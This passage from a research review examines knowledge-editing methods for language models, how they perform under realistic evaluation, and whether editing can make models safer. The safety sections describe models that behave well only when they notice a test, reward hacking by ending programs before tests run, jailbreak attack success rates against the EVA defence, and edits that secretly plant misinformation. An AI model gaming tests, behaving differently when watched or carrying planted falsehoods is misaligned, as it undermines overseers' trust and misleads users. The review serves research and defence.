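StableEdit's GLUE scores stayed close to the original model's through 30,000 edits. Its specificity was higher than the unedited model's, so specificity can't be measuring preservation alone. The edits may also have taught the model the format of the questions. On WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata, StableEdit's efficacy on Llama-3-8B still fell from 81.2% after about 17,000 edits to 72.4% after 500,000.

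One of the paper's main arguments for normalization shows only that StableEdit needs it to make edits at all, not that it keeps the model from breaking down. When Ma and colleagues removed normalization from StableEdit on Mistral-7B, efficacy on WikiBigEdit fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which they call a dramatic collapse. But the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and the other four scores matched the unedited model's almost exactly. Without normalization, the edits seem to have done almost nothing, probably because the step size was far too small for gradients that had not been rescaled. The directions of the updates in GPT-J are better evidence for normalization, since consecutive updates were nearly at right angles to each other with it and far from that without it.

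Another approach is to store the edits outside the weights. Fang and colleagues' method, HoReN, keeps a list of keys, each with a vector to add to one layer's output. When a new prompt's key points in nearly the same direction as a stored one, HoReN adds the corresponding vector. After 50,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, efficacy, generalization and specificity were all still about 89% or higher. However, the list grows with every edit, and answers are slower. After 1,000 edits, each query takes about 100 milliseconds, compared with 30 for a model edited with AlphaEdit.

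### Tests closer to real use

The usual tests make edits look much more successful than they would be in practice. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions from three standard question-answering datasets that a model had answered wrongly, and edited in the right answers. They tested six methods, including ROME with the corrected keys, on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For single edits, average success was 95.6% under the usual evaluation and 38.9% under a realistic one (38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat alone).

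The realistic evaluation differs from the usual one in four ways. First, it puts an instruction before the question, as an ordinary user's software might. Second, the model has to write the whole answer, whereas the usual evaluation gives it the correct earlier words at each step, a method called teacher forcing. To test "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", for example, teacher forcing supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" even if the model would have begun with another name. Third, another language model judges the whole answer, while the usual evaluation counts matching tokens. Fourth, the answer continues until the model ends it, instead of being cut off at the length of the correct one.

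Yang and colleagues tested these changes on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, and the figures are efficacy percentages. GRACE and WISE store edits in separate modules, and HoReN builds on GRACE's design.

| Evaluation | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With an instruction | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
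| Model writes its own answer | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Language model as judge | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For ROME, MEMIT and WISE, the last change did the most damage. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, repeating it or adding something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* had reported a hint of such problems. About 70% of the facts edited in as zsRE questions did not appear when the model was given a sentence to complete. One model answered the edited question about Martha Neumark's birth year with 1904, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

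After 1,000 edits in a row, average success in the realistic evaluation was only 9.3%. Most of that came from FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, which averaged 40.5% but ruined most answers to unrelated questions. The other methods averaged about 3%, and corrected ROME had a 0.1% success rate on each model. Making all 1,000 edits in one batch helped MEMIT, but its success rate stayed below 30%.

The ROME result is hard to reconcile with the 97.9% that Gupta and colleagues found after 5,000 edits. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because they only tested whether the new object was more probable than the old one. But scoring can't explain all of it. On GPT-J, the new object was on average 72 percentage points more probable than the old one, while ROME's success in the tests by Yang and colleagues was at most 11.4%, even under the usual evaluation. The models and questions also differed, and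 neither study separates these factors.

Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, UltraEdit or StableEdit, so the stability of these methods under realistic conditions remains open. In their tests, MEND, which also uses lifelong normalization, scored zero after 1,000 edits. But MEND also failed most of the standard tests by Ma and colleagues, so its result is weak evidence about the newer editors. Ma and colleagues count an edit as successful if the model's top prediction matches the target. They cite the 2025 critique of such scores and leave the issue to future work. Fang and colleagues do make the model write its own answer, always choosing the most probable next token, but they cut it off at the target's length and give credit for partial matches. Their scores could therefore fail to reflect the kind of rambling that lowered the other methods' scores.

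Neither 2026 paper runs a full ripple test like RippleEdits. Fang and colleagues leave reasoning across several edits to future work. Ma and colleagues come closer with the two-step questions in WikiBigEdit, which require combining two related facts. After about 17,000 edits with StableEdit, four models answered 35 to 38% of these questions correctly, compared with 22 to 30% before editing, while efficacy on the edited facts themselves was 69 to 81%. AlphaEdit did far worse. Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit had 63.2% efficacy but answered only 0.01% of the two-step questions correctly.

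## Can editing facts make a model safer?

Editing can make a model harder to trick into giving harmful answers. It is a poor way to remove dangerous knowledge, and locate-then-edit methods are also bad at changing what a model believes. Ripple effects matter most for changing beliefs, because a new belief is of little use if the model doesn't draw its consequences. Removal fails if the model can still reach the knowledge by another route, and blocking every route takes many edits, so both ripple effects and catastrophic forgetting limit it. Ripple effects matter less when teaching a model to refuse certain requests, but developers would have to keep editing as new attacks appear, and the damage to the model could add up.

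### Changing what a model believes

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false. For example, a model that notices a safety test may behave well only for the test, so *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) suggests making it believe that nobody is testing it. This only works if the model acts on the belief and doesn't just repeat it.

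Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply three methods could implant 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

| Type of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
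| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it is true. This partly answers the objection that an isolated edit doesn't determine what else should change. For example, in describing a world with inverse cube gravity, they can specify whether the Earth's year is still the same length.

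The first method was prompting. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. They used 40,000 documents per fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, and generating the documents cost about $80. Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for questions about the fact's consequences.

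The third method, AlphaEdit, needs a short subject and object, so the researchers split each description into single-sentence claims. Some of these were still awkward, such as the false claim that a 2022 abortion amendment in Kansas passed by 52% to 48%. If they wrote only "the amendment", the model couldn't connect it to the other claims. If they kept the context, the key came to represent the whole phrase and not just the subject. Editing in many rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. AlphaEdit was not designed for such claims, so these results are weak evidence of how well it handles a simple triple.

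Slocum and colleagues measured belief in three ways. The first, generality, was whether a model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. One false fact was that the standard oven temperature for cakes is 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven (a practical task), describe safety rules for bakery kitchens (a causal consequence) and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Prompted and document-trained models generally reasoned from the false temperature, though they did so less often in practical tasks when the fact was egregiously false. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests.

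The second measure was robustness. The researchers told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, and AlphaEdit did poorly again. Document-trained models usually kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Egregious facts were an exception: a model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Longer reasoning made little difference. A document-trained Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

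The third measure examined internal representations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, after both prompting and document finetuning. But prompted models abandoned the same claims when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

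In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to tell true from false. With document finetuning, the probes missed all the false events set after the training data ended and three of the five set before then, but caught the subtle and egregious falsehoods. The researchers note that a probe may detect a difference even if the model believes the false fact. For example, the synthetic documents used more words that express surprise, and a probe could pick up on that.

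Later work suggests that a model can pass most of these tests without the belief guiding its later behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score in training, for example by ending a program before any tests run. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable prevents this wider misbehaviour, so Jose and Stastny tried to implant that view beforehand with about 56,000 documents. Their Llama 3.3 70B model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even in debates.

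After the model learned to cheat, however, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did make the model adopt those views once it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that document finetuning can add a new association but does not easily override an old one. The belief they tried to change was also a value judgement, a kind of belief that Slocum and colleagues did not test.

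*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) also found that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's stated opinions on those subjects but not its behaviour in related tasks. The smart oven test is easier in one respect, because the model has to choose a temperature to write the code.

Document finetuning also has side effects. The models in the 2025 study mentioned the implanted subject too often, although adding web pages and putting a marker before each document reduced this. Sutradhar and Roger found that document finetuning also made Qwen3-8B much worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, while its scores on standard ability tests hardly changed. As an alternative, they trained one model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, it treated new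 facts as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. The trained model kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, but it gave up its beliefs under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about one fact.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Changing one answer does not delete the knowledge behind it. Suppose an edit stops a model from naming Paris as the capital of France. The model may still contain the facts that the French president lives in Paris and that the parliament meets there, and anyone can work out the capital from those. Unchanged facts like these are errors when an edit is meant to update a model, but they leak the answer when it is meant to remove knowledge. Dangerous skills are even harder to remove, because they draw on many facts, most of which have harmless uses. Researchers have also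 recovered supposedly deleted facts from edited models, so a model's failure to give an answer doesn't prove that the information is gone.

Unlearning methods go further than editing and try to remove a whole area of knowledge, but they can remove too much. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia to test models on 12,895 topics at varying distances from the targeted biological knowledge. All eight unlearning methods tested also lowered accuracy on other topics, including increasingly distant ones, though the pattern of damage differed between methods. Removing knowledge of virology, for example, can harm a model's knowledge of allergies. A developer therefore has to choose between leaving related facts that could reveal the removed information and damaging knowledge that doctors or students need.

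Another option is to use synthetic documents to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. The results on belief suggest that this would work best where the model already knows little. When challenged, the model rejected the facts that fit badly with the rest of its knowledge, and a model that knows a dangerous subject well has more knowledge that a falsehood could contradict.

### Teaching a model to refuse

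The best evidence for editing as a safety tool comes from defending against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adapts MEMIT to link harmful concepts to a refusal, instead of linking a subject to a new fact.

Another language model first picks out the word that carries the harmful intent, such as "hack", and the researchers average the word's key over many sentences. They then look for a value that makes the model being edited reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", while penalizing changes to its answers to harmless prompts. They use MEMIT's formula to write these key-value pairs into several layers.

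The researchers tested five models with three kinds of automated attack on four sets of harmful requests. The table shows the attacks' average success rate. For the "old attacks" column, they reused prompts they had generated against the unedited model. For the "new attacks" column, they ran the attacks again on the edited model. MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversation from 1 to 10.

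| Model | Before editing (%) | Old attacks (%) | New attacks (%) | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 6.77 | 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.89 | 6.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.93 | 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.79 | 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4 | 1.2 | 11.3 | 8.82 | 8.48 |

The column for new attacks matters most because real attackers can adapt to the model. For Qwen2.5, attacks succeeded about nine times as often once the researchers regenerated them, but the rate was still far below the original. The researchers kept the attacks' original settings and did not design a new attack to beat the defence, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

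Editing Vicuna with EVA took 0.4 hours on one graphics card and did not slow the model's answers. Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains a model's internal representations, took an hour and blocked nearly as many attacks, but it lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score to 5.25. EVA also lowered the MT-Bench scores of four of the five models, by between 0.34 and 0.58 points, and reduced Mistral's score for summarizing dialogues from 0.255 to 0.205.

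These tests of general conversation and summarizing may miss the most likely side effect, refusing harmless questions that share words with harmful ones. Factual edits often carry over to negated prompts, so a defence based on the same update could treat "How do I protect my account from a hack?" like a request to hack one. The penalty for changing harmless answers should reduce such refusals.

Editing also seems better at adding a single response than at teaching judgement. When Wang and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 to give a reason suited to each request, one type of attack still succeeded 21% of the time. When they used the single stock refusal instead, the success rate fell to 0.8%. The stock refusal is easier to write into the model because every harmful key can point to the same reply. It also has almost no consequences to work out, which may be why editing works better here than for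 changing beliefs.

Wang and colleagues present EVA as a way to patch new weaknesses as they appear. This would require sequential editing, which eventually breaks a model when done with MEMIT. Testing a single round of editing can't show how many patches a model could take before it breaks.

### What happens to safeguards and edits over time

Edits made for reasons other than safety may weaken a model's existing safeguards. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited Llama-2-7B with six methods and reported that even a few dozen edits could make it less safe. They measured safety with TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, in which the model classifies statements as toxic or not.

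Neither test checks whether a model refuses a harmful request, so they are a poor measure of safeguards. Many methods also scored better after 100 edits than after fewer, which Li and colleagues attribute to severe disruption of the model's knowledge. If a broken model can score higher on safety, a small drop in the score is hard to interpret. The study gives developers good reason to retest a model after editing it, but doesn't establish how much editing weakens its refusals.

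A safety edit also has to survive later changes to the model. Developers often fine-tune open models for their own purposes, and Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested whether factual edits survive this. They fine-tuned edited models on 170,000 commonsense reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. These are the efficacy scores for 100 zsRE edits, in per cent. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

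| Model and method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama 2, so it does not reliably preserve or remove edits. AlphaEdit was designed to be gentler on the model, but its edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's. The study did not include edits that teach refusals, which could decay at a different rate.

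Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily bring back the old fact, either. In five of six set-ups on CounterFact, Llama 2 ranked the edited answer above the original 47 to 49% of the time after full fine-tuning, about the rate expected from guessing. Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the edited layers removes edits effectively but slightly reduces performance on other tasks. Their paper is inconsistent about fine-tuning only the remaining layers, which destroys more edits than full fine-tuning according to the abstract but helps to preserve them according to the introduction.

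### Editing as a threat

The same tools can make a model less safe. Paul Youssef and colleagues argued in 2025 that editing is a risk in itself because it takes little compute and others may not notice the change. Someone could alter an open model and share it, and the altered facts could spread to products built on that copy. Cheng and colleagues, including Youssef, cite this danger as one reason to study whether edits survive fine-tuning, and they found that some edits to GPT-J do.

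*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested edits that introduce misinformation, bias or unsafe behaviour, and concluded that such edits are hard to detect because the model's general abilities remain largely intact. The paper's figures suggest that this conclusion is too strong for edits to the weights. In three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, ROME and MEMIT planted the false answer 72 to 99% of the time, but half or more of the answers that should have stayed the same also changed (specificity was 37 to 50%). The false fact carried over to related questions in only 39 to 58% of cases.

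The limits of editing also restrict attackers. Follow-up questions can more easily expose a false fact if the model's related answers don't fit it, and many edits may visibly damage the model. These limits offer less protection against a single false claim, such as a wrong drug dosage, which can do harm even if no related answers change. The side effects are also obvious only to someone who knows what to ask or can compare the edited model with the original.

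Banning editing tools would achieve little, since anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune them. Checking where a model came from is more useful. If a developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the original file, users can detect any change to the weights without guessing which fact someone altered. This doesn't help with openly fine-tuned versions, because their weights are supposed to differ. Users of those versions have to trust whoever made the changes or test the answers that matter most to them.
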